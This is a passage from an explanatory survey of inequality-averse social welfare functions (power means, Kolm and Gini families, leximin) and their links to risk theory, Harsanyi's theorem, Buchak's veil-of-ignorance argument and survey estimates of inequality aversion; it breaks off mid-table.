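For Kolm functions, the condition is α > (ln r)/(a − b). In the example, a = 5, b = 4 and r = 2, so the power-mean ranking agrees with leximin once |q| exceeds 3.1, and the Kolm ranking does once α exceeds 0.69. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the rankings actually switch slightly earlier, at |q| ≈ 2.6 and α ≈ 0.66.

The threshold depends on the pair. Leximin ranks (1.01, 1.01, 1.01) above X, but the power mean does so only when |q| exceeds 110, and replacing 1.01 with 1.001 raises the threshold to about 1,100. No finite exponent works for every pair, but for a finite list of options, any |q| above the highest threshold among the pairs works for all of them. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) uses this fact to show that maximizing a sum of powers gives a leximin solution once the exponent is low enough.

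This result requires equal weights. Leximin treats (1, 2) and (2, 1) as equally good, but if the two people have weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the power mean ranks (1, 2) higher at every finite q, because the worse-off person in (1, 2) has the smaller weight. The weights no longer affect the value at the limit, but they still break ties between distributions with the same minimum.

The rank-weight formula that Donaldson and Weymark introduced also leads to leximin as δ grows. The ranks above rank k have a combined weight of ((n − k)/n)^δ, which becomes negligible compared with the weight of rank k itself. With three people and δ = 10, the weights are in the proportions 58,025 : 1,023 : 1. Any gain at the lowest rank that changes therefore eventually outweighs all losses above it. In the example, (3, 5, 5) becomes better when δ exceeds 2.32.

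Another set of rank weights with the same limit gives each rank a fixed fraction β of the weight of the next worse-off rank. In *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams*, Asheim and Zuber (2012) apply such weights to an infinite sequence of generations and obtain a version of leximin as β approaches zero. In the three-person example, the switch comes at β = 1/4.

The mix of the mean and the minimum never makes this switch. Both distributions have a minimum of 3, but (3, 4, 9) has the higher mean, so it ranks higher at every t below 1. As t approaches 1, the ranking tends to a rule that gives absolute priority to the worst-off person and breaks ties by the sum, which makes it utilitarian about everyone else.

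*An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings* identifies axioms that lead to such mixes. It first shows that four axioms, including continuity and the Pigou-Dalton principle, make the ranking depend only on the average and the minimum. The principle here must be the weak version, under which a transfer never makes things worse, because (1, 5, 9) and X have the same average and minimum, so the ranking treats them as equally good.

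Schneider and Kim (2020) argue in *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice* that the mix of mean and minimum explains observed choices that violate standard theory. One is a social version of the Allais paradox, a well-known departure from expected utility in choices under risk. An unusual feature of the mix could produce such choices. Suppose 100 people are at 0 and are raised to 1 one at a time. Each increase adds 0.01 to the mean, but only the last also raises the minimum, from 0 to 1.

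### What "more averse to inequality" means

Within each family, a higher η, α, δ or t means more aversion to inequality under the usual definition, which is adapted from the one that the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed for aversion to risk. One rule is at least as averse to inequality as another if its equally distributed equivalent is never higher for the same distribution. In other words, whenever the less averse rule ranks an equal distribution above an unequal one, so does the more averse rule.

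The definition also shows why the parameters have no common scale. A value of 1 gives X an equivalent of 3.42 for η, 2.05 for α and 5.00 for δ. If a rule adds up g(u), its aversion at utility level u is the rate at which the slope of g falls, divided by the slope. This is η/u for a power mean but α at every level for a Kolm function, so converting one parameter into another does not solve the problem.

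The geometric mean and the Kolm function with α = 0.1 are thus equally averse at u = 10. The geometric mean is more averse below that level and less averse above it, so neither rule is more averse overall. For X, the geometric mean gives the lower value, 3.42 against 4.34, but for (10, 40, 100) it gives the higher one, 34.2 against 20.5.

Between the geometric mean and the ordinary Gini function (δ = 2), neither is always higher, either. For (4, 5, 6), the Gini function gives 4.56 and the geometric mean gives 4.93, but for (0.01, 5, 10), the Gini function gives 2.78 and the geometric mean gives 0.79.

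Some functions from different families can still be ranked. The ordinary Gini function is at least as averse to inequality as the power mean with η = 0.5 for every distribution. This power mean is the square of the average square root, which multiplies out to the average of √(uᵢuⱼ) over all pairs of random draws. The ordinary Gini function averages the lower of uᵢ and uⱼ over the same pairs, and the lower of two numbers never exceeds their geometric mean. For X, the Gini function equals 3.00 and the power mean equals 4.22.

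Matching the families on a single judgement, such as that X and Y are equally good, does not make them agree on others. At their switching points, the power mean and the Kolm function both value X and Y at 3.94, but the one-parameter Gini function values them at 3.72 and the mix values them at 3.67. The four rules therefore disagree about whether (3.8, 3.8, 3.8) is better than X. Araar and Duclos combine both kinds of aversion in one function. Raising either η or δ lowers its equivalent, so no single number describes its degree of aversion.

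### When more aversion favours the more unequal distribution

The Arrow-Pratt definition covers only choices between an equal distribution and an unequal one. Bosmans (2005), in *Comparing Degrees of Inequality Aversion*, finds this too narrow, because people also judge which of two unequal distributions is more unequal. He prefers the Lorenz criterion, under which a distribution is less unequal if the worst-off person has at least as large a share of the total, the two worst-off people together have at least as large a share, and so on, with at least one share larger. One rule is then more inequality-averse than another only if it chooses the less unequal distribution whenever the other does.

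His example consists of the distributions (19, 57, 76) and (20, 20, 130). The worst-off person has 12.5 per cent of the total in the first and 11.8 per cent in the second. The two worst-off people together have 50 and 23.5 per cent, so (19, 57, 76) is less unequal. The utilitarian mean ranks (20, 20, 130) higher because its total is larger. Power means rank (19, 57, 76) higher when η is between 0.403 and 14.51. Above that range, they rank (20, 20, 130) higher again because its minimum is larger. Raising η from 1 to 15 therefore switches the choice to the more unequal distribution.

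Kolm functions prefer (19, 57, 76) only when α is between about 0.006 and 0.69, and the one-parameter Gini functions only when δ is between about 1.33 and 8.96. In all three families, a rule close to the minimum gives so much weight to the worst-off person's last unit of utility that the division of the rest doesn't affect the ranking.

X and Y switch only once because the ratio between neighbours is smaller in Y at both steps, 1.33 and 1.25 against 4 and 2.5 in X. Bosmans proves that if only such cases count as reductions in inequality, separable rules rank in the same order of aversion as under the Arrow-Pratt definition.

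Under the Lorenz criterion, by contrast, he concludes that no two power means with different values of η can be compared. He overlooks an exception, the utilitarian mean. If a distribution is less unequal and its mean is at least as high, its running totals from the worst-off person upwards are also at least as high, so every power mean with η above 0 prefers it. Any such power mean therefore chooses the less unequal distribution whenever the utilitarian mean does. The objection still holds when both values of η are positive. η remains useful, but a higher η means greater concern for the worse off, which is not always the same as a stronger dislike of inequality.

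Bosmans leaves open which families would pass the Lorenz test, but expects any solution to involve a sacrifice, such as giving up separability. The mix of the mean and the minimum passes. For positive utilities, its value is the mean times (1 − t + ts), where s is the minimum divided by the mean. A less unequal distribution never has a lower s, so raising t never lowers its score relative to the other's. Once the mix ranks the less unequal distribution first, it does so at every higher t. In Bosmans's example, it ranks (20, 20, 130) first at every t, because both the mean and the minimum are higher. As he expected, the mix is not separable, and transfers among people above the minimum don't change its value.

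### Extreme aversion to inequality

Hammond (1975), in *A note on extreme inequality aversion*, showed that leximin is the limit of the power means. Jack Meyer, also in 1975, and later Peter Lambert extended the result to all rules that satisfy continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability. Leximin prefers one distribution to another exactly when, beyond some degree of inequality aversion, every such rule ranks the first at least as high. The extension covers every separable way of increasing inequality aversion, including the Kolm functions.

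Bosmans (2006), in *Measuring economic inequality and inequality aversion*, drops separability and finds that the limit is a class of rules, which he calls weakly maximin. They all prefer the distribution in which the worst-off person is better off, but they may break ties in any way that respects anonymity and strong Pareto. The class includes leximin and the rule that breaks ties by the mean. Bosmans doubts that many people would call the second rule extremely averse to inequality. Its tie-breaking could often matter in practice, for example when a tax reform leaves the guaranteed minimum income unchanged.

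If aversion to inequality is judged by the Lorenz criterion, no rule that satisfies strong Pareto is the most averse, as an example from Bosmans shows. The geometric mean prefers (19, 57, 76) to (20, 20, 130), and leximin prefers (19.5, 19.5, 19.5) to (19, 57, 76). The most averse rule would have to be at least as averse as both, so it would have to share both preferences. But strong Pareto ranks (20, 20, 130) above (19.5, 19.5, 19.5), because everyone is better off. The three preferences form a cycle, so no ranking can contain them all.

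## Risk, unanimity and the veil of ignorance

If we replace the three people in X = (1, 4, 10) with three equally likely outcomes for one person, the distribution becomes a gamble. The equally distributed equivalent becomes the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that this person would find as good as the gamble. Every social welfare function that treats people alike therefore has a counterpart in the theory of individual choice under risk.

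In the standard theory, a person assigns a number g(x) to each outcome x and chooses the gamble with the highest expected g. If g is the square root, the gamble X is as good as getting 4.22 for certain, which is also its power mean at q = 0.5. The measure of aversion at a given level x is η/x for a power mean and α for a Kolm function. Economists call this measure absolute risk aversion. Multiplying it by x gives relative risk aversion, so power means have constant relative risk aversion and Kolm functions have constant absolute risk aversion. At η = 1, an even chance of doubling or halving one's wealth is exactly as good as keeping it, whether one owns 100 or 100,000. At α = 0.1, it is worth paying up to 4.34 units to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10, however much one owns.

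Gini functions correspond to theories in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. In the economist Menahem Yaari's "dual theory" (1987), g is a straight line and only the weights express aversion to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak applies rank weights to utilities. In her theory, the best outcomes with total probability p together get the weight r(p), where r is the person's risk function. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) gives the example of a job at a start-up. The job offers a utility of at least 1, with an 80 per cent chance of a further 3, a 30 per cent chance of another 2 on top of that, and a 1 per cent chance of 1 more again. Its expected utility is 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01 = 4.01. If r(p) = p², its value is 1 + 1.92 + 0.18 + 0.0001 = 3.10, so a secure job with a utility of 4 is better. The function r(p) = p^δ gives the one-parameter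 weights of Donaldson and Weymark, and δ = 2 is the ordinary Gini case.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Actual policies have uncertain effects, so they involve both distributions and gambles. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem about such policies that threatens all three families. Suppose that each individual maximizes expected utility, and that society ranks policies by the expected value of some function W of their outcomes. Suppose also that society prefers whatever everyone prefers and is indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent. Then W must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

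A coin toss shows why. If a fair coin decides between (4, 0) and (0, 4), both people have an expected utility of 2. They are therefore indifferent between the coin and (2, 2) for certain, and society must be too:

½W(4, 0) + ½W(0, 4) = W(2, 2).

The same reasoning applies to any two distributions and the point halfway between them. The only continuous functions that always satisfy this equation are weighted sums plus a constant.

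The conflict is clearer if the certain alternative is slightly worse, at (1.9, 1.9). Both people then prefer the coin flip, but an inequality-averse rule can rank each of its outcomes far below the certain alternative.

| Rule | Either outcome of the coin | (1.9, 1.9) | Expected utilities from the coin, (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean, q = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Kolm, α = 1 | 0.67 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
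| Gini, weights 3/4 and 1/4 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

Rescaling W does not help, because the two outcomes of the coin are equally good and both are worse than (1.9, 1.9).

Sen, and later Weymark, questioned whether the theorem supports utilitarianism at all. Its utilities represent people's preferences between gambles and may not measure well-being. Suppose 4 and 0 are amounts of well-being and both people maximize the expected square root of their well-being. The coin is then worth only 1 to each of them, so they prefer 1.9 for certain. Harsanyi's sum becomes a sum of square roots of well-being, which ranks distributions as the power mean at q = 0.5 does. This removes the conflict only if society is exactly as averse to inequality as its members are to risk.

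### Outcomes first or expected utilities first

An "ex post" method applies the social welfare function to each possible outcome and then combines the results. An "ex ante" method first calculates each person's expected utility and then applies the function to those numbers. For a utilitarian and a fixed population, the two always agree, because the average of the expected utilities equals the expected average utility. In the example, the ex post method chooses (1.9, 1.9) and overrides a unanimous preference. The ex ante method chooses the coin, although the coin is certain to produce an outcome that the social welfare function ranks lower.

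The ex ante method violates the principle that if one option has a better outcome whatever happens, we should choose it. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, calls this principle statewise dominance and points out that violating it can mean refusing free information. Suppose we can look at the coin before choosing between its result and (1.9, 1.9). Whichever side is up, we will choose (1.9, 1.9), so looking is worth 1.9. Choosing the coin without looking is worth 2 by the ex ante method, so by that method we should not look.

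The ex post method's violation is easier to defend. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that we should decide as we would with full information. In the example, the two people agree only because neither knows who will lose. We already know that one of them will end up with 0 and would then prefer to have had 1.9, so their agreement matters less than it first seems to.

Inequality cannot justify overriding both people's preference when they share the same fate. Suppose the coin decides between (4, 4) and (0, 0). Both people again prefer it to (1.9, 1.9), and no outcome contains any inequality. If we average the square roots of utility, the coin is worth 1 and (1.9, 1.9) is worth about 1.38, so we override both people. If we average the equally distributed equivalents instead, the coin is worth 2 and (1.9, 1.9) is worth 1.9, so we choose the coin. *Assessing risky social situations* describes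 criteria that, like this second one, behave as ex ante criteria do when risk generates no inequality.

But averaging the equivalents violates separability. Suppose one person can have either 1.9 for certain or a coin toss between 4 and 0, and the choice does not affect a second person. At q = 0.5, the coin toss is better if the second person has 0 (0.50 against 0.48) but worse if the second person has 1 (1.25 against 1.41).

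### Fair chances

Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's theorem in 1967, questioning whether society should maximize an expected value. Bradley and Stefánsson explain his idea with two patients who have equal claims to a single kidney. An impartial planner would rather hold a lottery than give the kidney to one of them outright. If a patient has a utility of 4 with the kidney and 0 without it, the planner chooses between (4, 0) for certain and a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Every anonymous ex post method ranks these options equally, because it treats (4, 0) and (0, 4) as equally good. The ex ante method ranks the lottery higher, which gives each patient an expected utility of 2.

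One way to defend the ex post method is to describe the outcomes more fully. Perhaps having had a fair chance is worth 0.1 units to the patient who loses. The lottery then leads to (4, 0.1) or (0.1, 4), each with a power mean of 1.34 at q = 0.5, compared with 1 for (4, 0). But a person's utility now depends on what might have happened as well as on what did, so an analyst cannot evaluate an outcome without knowing which lottery produced it.

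Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler looked for a rule that responds to both chances and outcomes. The example in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997) is to average an ex post and an ex ante Gini evaluation. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the results are:

| Prospect | Ex post | Ex ante | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin: (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
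| (1.9, 1.9) for certain | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Coin: (4, 4) or (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average ranks the kidney lottery above giving the kidney to one patient without a lottery, but below (1.9, 1.9). It is no longer a Gini function, but it still belongs to the broader class of rules that take the lowest of several weighted means. Each two-person Gini score is the lower of two weighted means, and the average combines three of these scores, for heads, for tails and for the expected utilities. It is therefore the lowest of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 weighted means of the four utilities.

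The compromise violates both principles, though by less than the pure methods do. It ranks (1.9, 1.9) above the first coin, although both people prefer the coin. It also ranks that coin above a certain (4.1, 0), which scores 1.03, although (4.1, 0) is better whichever side comes up. With more than 90 per cent of the weight on the ex ante score, the rule would respect unanimity in this example but be still closer to the pure ex ante method.

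Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, apply a Gini function to people's average allocations and add a quadratic term for how their fortunes are correlated. The resulting measure can favour both shared fates and lotteries over unfair allocations.

### Buchak's argument for rank weights

Harsanyi had another argument for utilitarianism, published in 1953, that uses choice under risk to test impartiality. A person chooses between distributions without knowing who they will be, behind what Rawls later called a veil of ignorance. Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being each person and argued that the chooser should maximize expected utility, which favours X over Y = (3, 4, 5). Rawls denied that people behind the veil could assign probabilities and argued for maximin, which favours Y.

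Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but changes the theory of choice. Her argument has five premises:

1. People behind the veil agree on the utility of each position in society.
2. They assign an equal probability to being each person.
3. They maximize risk-weighted expected utility.
4. We should ascribe to them the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.
5. Their preferences determine which distributions are better.

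Society should therefore use rank weights, applying to shares of people the same function that the most cautious reasonable person applies to probabilities. If that function is p², the rule is the ordinary Gini function, which ranks Y above X. Curving the utilities, as a power mean does, would not fit Harsanyi's framework, because his utilities already include a person's attitude to risk. Someone who accepts both his utilities and his veil can reach an inequality-averse rule only by changing the probability weights.

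Most of the moral content is in the fourth premise, which Buchak defends with the case of an acquaintance whose shoulder injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might choose heat for yourself, but you should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know. Knowing that most people would take the risk doesn't justify choosing heat for them, although knowing that most people like chocolate is a good enough reason to buy a stranger chocolate ice cream.

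She explains this caution by our need to justify the choice afterwards. Any disappointing result needs a justification, but a worse result needs a stronger one, so we shouldn't be neutral about risk when we choose for someone else. We shouldn't use maximin either, because we also owe an explanation to a person who misses a large benefit.

Buchak can also use this account to answer Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. Individuals may take more risks with their own lives than the cautious default allows, but nobody may impose the same trade-offs between different people. She thinks this explains why people tend to accept more risk for themselves than inequality between others.

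The argument doesn't determine the weights, because Buchak doesn't draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution. It also depends heavily on the fourth premise. Experiments suggest that people typically give extra weight to both very good and very bad outcomes. Buchak notes that using this attitude behind the veil would favour the very best off as well as the very worst off.

### Nebel's objection

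Buchak's theory removes the original conflict over the coin. If both people use weights of 3/4 and 1/4 for risk, the coin is worth only 1 to each of them, so both prefer (1.9, 1.9), which the Gini function also ranks higher. Nebel shows that people's preferences and the Gini ranking still conflict in other cases. His examples involve two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states. In the table below, each pair gives Cat's utility and then Dan's, and the weights for both ranks and risks are 3/4 and 1/4.

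| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | Ex post | Ex ante | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (32, 32) | (56, 24) | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | (32, 28) | (60, 32) | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | (24, 32) | (56, 32) | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | (52, 24) | (24, 52) | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The ex post method applies the Gini function in each state and then weights the two scores for risk. It ranks C above D because C scores 32 in both states while D scores 29 or 39, and it penalizes that variation even though neither person faces this risk. But Cat and Dan both prefer D. It is worth 39 instead of 38 to Cat and 29 instead of 26 to Dan, and each would prefer it whatever their attitude to risk.

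The ex ante method calculates what each prospect is worth to Cat and to Dan and then applies the Gini function. It ranks E, which is worth 32 to both, above D. But D has the better distribution in both states, with scores of 29 and 39 compared with E's 26 and 38.

Nebel argues that Buchak's chooser would use neither method, because someone behind the veil does not know who they are or which state is actual, and so faces four equally likely possibilities. From worst to best, these have weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. This method ranks D first, which is sensible, but it also ranks F above both C and E. That violates statewise dominance, because C has a better distribution than F in every state (32 to 31), and unanimity, because E is worth more than F to both people (also 32 to 31).

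The source of the problem is the failure of separability, which lets the unaffected middle person's utility reverse the Gini ranking of X and Y. Consider two prospects that depend on a coin:

- The first gives (3, 4, 5) on heads and (1, 100, 10) on tails.
- The second gives (1, 4, 10) on heads and (3, 100, 5) on tails.

The first prospect has the better distribution whichever way the coin lands, by 3.56 to 3.00 in one case and 15.00 to 14.44 in the other. Yet each person has the same chances of the same utilities in both prospects, so everyone is indifferent. If society should be indifferent when everyone is, it cannot also follow statewise dominance. Nebel shows that every rule that violates separability faces a choice of this kind.

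He does not claim to refute rank weights, and one could reject one of the two principles. But Buchak's argument makes it hard to reject either, because her theory of individual choice implies statewise dominance and her demand that we justify policies to each person supports unanimity. The objection therefore damages her derivation from the veil more than it damages the Gini functions themselves.

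Buchak (2022), in *Relative priority*, defends rank weights in a way that avoids these cases. She considers only distributions without risk, which she takes to be more fundamental, and argues that a person's rank affects how much their good counts but not how good their life is. Similarly, a weak link largely determines the strength of a chain, although its own strength does not depend on the other links.

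She answers the separability objection by making overall good relative to a group. An unaffected third person cannot change which option is better for the other two, but may change which is better for all three. We then have to decide whose good to promote, as we do when the interests of a family and a country conflict. This makes the reversals easier to understand, but it leaves open how to choose between the two coin prospects above, where everyone is indifferent but one always leads to a better distribution for the whole group.

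### Unknown chances and unknown class sizes

Harsanyi and Buchak assume that people behind the veil are sure of their chances. Nebel mentions a different criticism of Buchak's argument, by Orri Stefánsson, which concerns people who are unsure of their chances. For example, you might know that one coin is fair but not whether another has two heads or two tails. You may be equally confident of heads with either coin and still prefer to bet on the fair one. Decision theorists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

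Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion is a form of risk aversion, applied to chances instead of prizes. If ambiguity aversion is also reasonable, Buchak's fourth premise requires people behind the veil to have it. Her theory of choice cannot represent ambiguity aversion, so he replaces it with a theory in which chances can matter in themselves. This gives a broader egalitarian rule, in which the value of a person having a given level of well-being can depend on the whole distribution. Rank, the size of the gaps, or both may matter. The argument no longer singles out the Gini family, and it supports the utilitarian sum only if people are indifferent to what the chances were once they know the outcome.

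Buchak could reply that she includes the equal chances to represent the equal treatment of everyone, not as an estimate, so people behind the veil have nothing to be unsure about. On this view, ambiguity about actual policies still matters, but it belongs to the theory of choice under uncertainty, not to the ranking of known distributions.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the second premise for Rawls's question of how a society's basic institutions should distribute primary goods. To calculate their chance of belonging to each social class, people behind the veil would need to know how large each class would be under every principle they consider. Under average utilitarianism, class sizes depend on technology, labour markets and how much satisfaction people get from different jobs and wages. Weithman doubts that anyone could know all this in advance.

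Buchak considered such an objection in 2023. Suppose, she wrote, that we discovered general principles of human behaviour implying that a certain arrangement always puts 60 per cent of people in the upper class and 20 per cent in each of the other two. Knowing this would not tempt anyone to favour their own interests, so the veil need not hide it. If class sizes are morally irrelevant, the rule for choosing should ignore them.

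Weithman replies that the veil has to do more than prevent bias. Class sizes depend on particular features of a society, including inequalities of power in its labour markets, and some of these features may be unjust. Principles chosen with these features taken as given could not be used to criticize them. This is a reasonable worry about the founding principles of a society, and it applies to Harsanyi's argument as much as to Buchak's. It matters little when comparing X and Y, because the number of people at each level is part of the description of a distribution. Weithman allows that Buchak's framework may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources.

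## How much aversion to inequality people accept

None of the axioms fixes η, α or δ, so anyone who uses one of the functions has to choose a value. The usual method is to ask people about a simple trade-off and work out which parameter matches their answer. In Atkinson's leaky-bucket question, the respondent states the largest leak that still leaves a transfer from a richer to a poorer person worthwhile. For small transfers, this answer gives the parameter directly:

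η = −ln(1 − leak) / ln(richer/poorer) for the power mean,

α = −ln(1 − leak) / (richer − poorer) for the Kolm function.

Someone who would accept losing at most 60 per cent of a small transfer from a person at 10 to a person at 5 has an η of 1.32 in the power-mean family or an α of 0.18 in the Kolm family. In the Gini family, they give the poorer person's rank 2.5 times the weight of the richer person's.

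It isn't obvious that public opinion should settle an ethical parameter like inequality aversion. Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, defend using surveys to set it by appealing to Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. On this view, a majority can be wrong, but a theory that conflicts with most people's considered judgements should be reconsidered.

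### Equal percentages

One can also choose η by deciding which leaky transfers a rule should allow. Fleurbaey and Zambrano report a result that Fleurbaey and Michel proved in 2001 about transfers in which the poorer person gains the same percentage that the richer person loses. For example, a 10 per cent transfer starting from (10, 20) leads to (11, 18), so half of what the richer person gives up is lost. η must be at least 2 if a power mean is never to rank the outcome of such a transfer as worse when the two people keep their order.

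The largest such transfer, at one third, shows why. It leaves both people at 13.33, the harmonic mean of 10 and 20 and therefore their equally distributed equivalent at η = 2. At any lower η the equivalent is higher, so the transfer makes things worse. The same happens with any other pair of starting levels.

The second principle applies the percentages to the final levels. At 10 per cent, the poorer person rises to 11.11 and the richer falls to 18.18, which wastes less. A transfer that reaches full equality gives (15, 15) and wastes nothing. The smallest transfers are now the most wasteful, still losing about half of what the richer person gives up, and approving them only requires an η of at least 1.

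An η of 2 therefore sounds moderate when described as equal percentages, but it also means that a tiny transfer to someone with half as much as the giver can be worthwhile even if 75 per cent of it is lost. Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect many people to accept the first description and hesitate over the second.

### Estimates for income, the environment and health

Venmans and Groom surveyed 363 students at the University of Mons in Belgium. In one question, a company wants to extract sand from a forest, which would close part of it to walkers. The student chooses between closing a larger area in a region with 15 per cent forest cover and a smaller area in a region with 10 per cent. The mean η for inequalities between regions at a single point in time was 2.9, so a hectare in the less forested region counted about as much as 3.2 hectares in the other. This figure concerns forests, clean air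 and soil fertility, although Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite it as an estimate for income. They also cite a mean of 3.27 for income, which Hurley and co-authors found in 2020 in a representative sample from Ontario.

Surveys about health usually find higher values. In *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026) asked Dutch adults about two groups with healthy life expectancies of 74 and 62 years. Programme A raises these to 81 and 65. Programme B raises the better-off group to 77 and the worse-off group to 70 in the first question, 69 in the second and so on down to 64. The median respondent chose B in the first four questions (down to 67) and A from the fifth (66). Robson and colleagues take the midpoint, 66.5, and so treat this respondent as indifferent between (81, 65) and (77, 66.5). For this respondent, 1.5 more years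 for the worse-off group make up for 4 fewer years for the better-off group.

All three families can represent this answer:

| Rule | Parameter | Value of a small gain at 62, relative to 74 | Better of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean | η = 5.36 | 2.58 | Y |
| Kolm | α = 0.074 per year | 2.44 | X |
| One-parameter Gini | δ = 1.42 | 2.67 | X |

The three functions give nearly the same results for the groups in the survey, but different results for X = (1, 4, 10) and Y = (3, 4, 5), even if we read those utilities as years. The longer life expectancy in the survey is only about 1.2 times the shorter, while the best-off person in X has ten times as much as the worst-off. Under the power mean with η = 5.36, a small gain to the worst-off person in X is worth about 229,000 times as much as the same gain to the best-off, compared with only about twice as much under the Kolm and Gini functions.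 The survey has no data on ratios as large as the one in X, so it can't show which extrapolation is right.

The high η also depends on counting years from birth. If we counted only years beyond 50, the two groups would have 24 and 12 years, and an exchange rate of 2.58 would imply an η of 1.37. An η for health therefore can't be compared with one for income, even if both come from the same people.

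Robson and colleagues list median values of 12.12 for the United States, 13.9 for Japan and 27.16 for Australia. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, found medians of 10.95 for η and 0.15 for α among 244 people. Large differences in η can come from small differences in answers. In the Dutch questionnaire, also choosing B in the fifth question raises a respondent's η from 5.36 to 10.95. A respondent who is indifferent in the sixth question has an infinite η, because the worse-off group gets the same under both programmes in that question.

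Some answers violate strong Pareto and so fit none of the functions. About 14 per cent of the Dutch respondents chose B in the sixth question, where the worse-off group gains nothing from it and the better-off group loses 4 years. About 6 per cent still chose it in the seventh, where it leaves both groups worse off. Some of these choices may reflect inattention, since choosing B every time accounted for 19.8 per cent of the classifiable answers from the least careful respondents but 4.9 per cent from the most careful. Of the 1,101 people who completed the survey, only 472 passed all the quality checks. Those who were older, poorer or less educated were less likely to pass, and weighting the results by age, sex and education may not fully correct for this.

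### From income to utility

A survey about income can't tell us directly how averse people are to unequal utilities. Suppose utility is income to the power 1 − ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how fast marginal utility falls. If a judge applies a power mean with parameter η to these utilities, the parameter for incomes is

η for income = ρ + (1 − ρ)η.

Venmans and Groom give an equivalent formula and acknowledge that their own estimates combine the two sources.

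Allowing for falling marginal utility lowers the estimate for utilities when the income parameter is below 1, but can raise it when the parameter is above 1. If utility is the square root of income, an income parameter of 0.75 corresponds to an η of 0.5, but an income parameter of 3 corresponds to an η of 5. The ratios between utilities are then smaller than the ratios between incomes, so a judge needs a higher η to reach the same exchange rate between incomes. If utility is the logarithm of income, a Kolm function of utilities fits instead, and an income parameter of 3 corresponds to an α of 2.

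Asking about utility itself is simpler. Layard and Oparina (2026) did this in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, using a representative British sample of 2,068 people and life satisfaction as the measure of utility. They believe no earlier published study had directly asked the public for its views on the distribution of utility in this sense. The median η was 0.48, close to the square-root rule, and ranks X above Y. At this value, a small gain to someone with half another person's life satisfaction counts 1.39 times as much as the same gain to the other person.

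This estimate is the most relevant to a ranking of utility vectors, and it is much lower than those for income, the environment or health. It still depends on where zero lies on the satisfaction scale and on whether equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in well-being.

### The same people give different answers

If people judged distributions by a power mean, their η would be the same in every question about the same good. Venmans and Groom tested this by asking the students about inequality over time as well as between regions. In every question, one level of environmental quality was 50 per cent higher than the other. The mean η was 2.9 for inequality between regions, 2.0 when the environment got worse over 20 years, and 1.4 when it improved. A second group of 183 students gave similar results in 2020.

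Politics may explain part of the difference. Students who had voted for green or left-wing parties were more averse to present inequality than other students, but less averse to inequality that favoured the future. They seem to care about both present inequality and future generations. A single η can't represent both concerns, because under a power mean a high η gives less weight to benefits for a better-off future.

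*Inequality Aversion in Health* (Horn, Norheim and Barra, 2025), a Norwegian survey, compared each respondent's answers about two distributions of health. The pooled medians from 946 responses were 3.52 for η and 0.05 for α, but each respondent's parameters did not match convincingly across the two distributions. This is evidence against treating either parameter as a stable trait, although careless answers could produce the same mismatch.

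Measured aversion to inequality may also depend on how the questions are asked. In *Specific Egalitarianism?*, Costa-Font and Cowell (2024) measured aversion to inequality in income and health in England, using both a direct trade-off and questions about an imaginary grandchild. If respondents don't know what position the grandchild will have in society, their answers will also depend on their attitude to risk.

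### How far one person may fall

Fleurbaey and Zambrano suggest asking people how far one person may fall so that another, who starts at the same level, can gain without limit. This question involves no leak, and the answer again gives the parameter. Under a Kolm function, the loss can be at most (ln 2)/α, because the gainer's term shrinks toward zero and the loser's term can therefore at most double. For a power mean with η above 1, the same reasoning gives z^(1−η) = 2y^(1−η), where y is the starting level and z the lowest acceptable one, so the protected share of the starting level is 2^(1/(1−η)). At η = 1 or below, no share is protected.

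If utility can't fall below zero, a Kolm function also gives no protection to anyone whose utility starts at or below (ln 2)/α. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider this a serious disadvantage.

Under a Gini function, a large enough gain to one person can make up for any loss to another, as long as the best-off rank has some weight. Starting from equality among n people, a loss of L to one person requires a gain of (λ₁/λₙ) × L to another. With the ordinary Gini weights, the gain has to be 2n − 1 times the loss, which is 5 times for three people but about 16 billion times for the world's population. In a large population, the Gini function may therefore protect people in practice, although it puts no limit on how much they can lose.

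The survey estimates imply very different levels of protection:

| Survey | What is unequal | η | Share protected by the power mean | Largest loss under Kolm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layard and Oparina, United Kingdom | Life satisfaction | 0.48 | None | |
| Venmans and Groom, Belgium | Environmental quality | 2.9 | 69% | |
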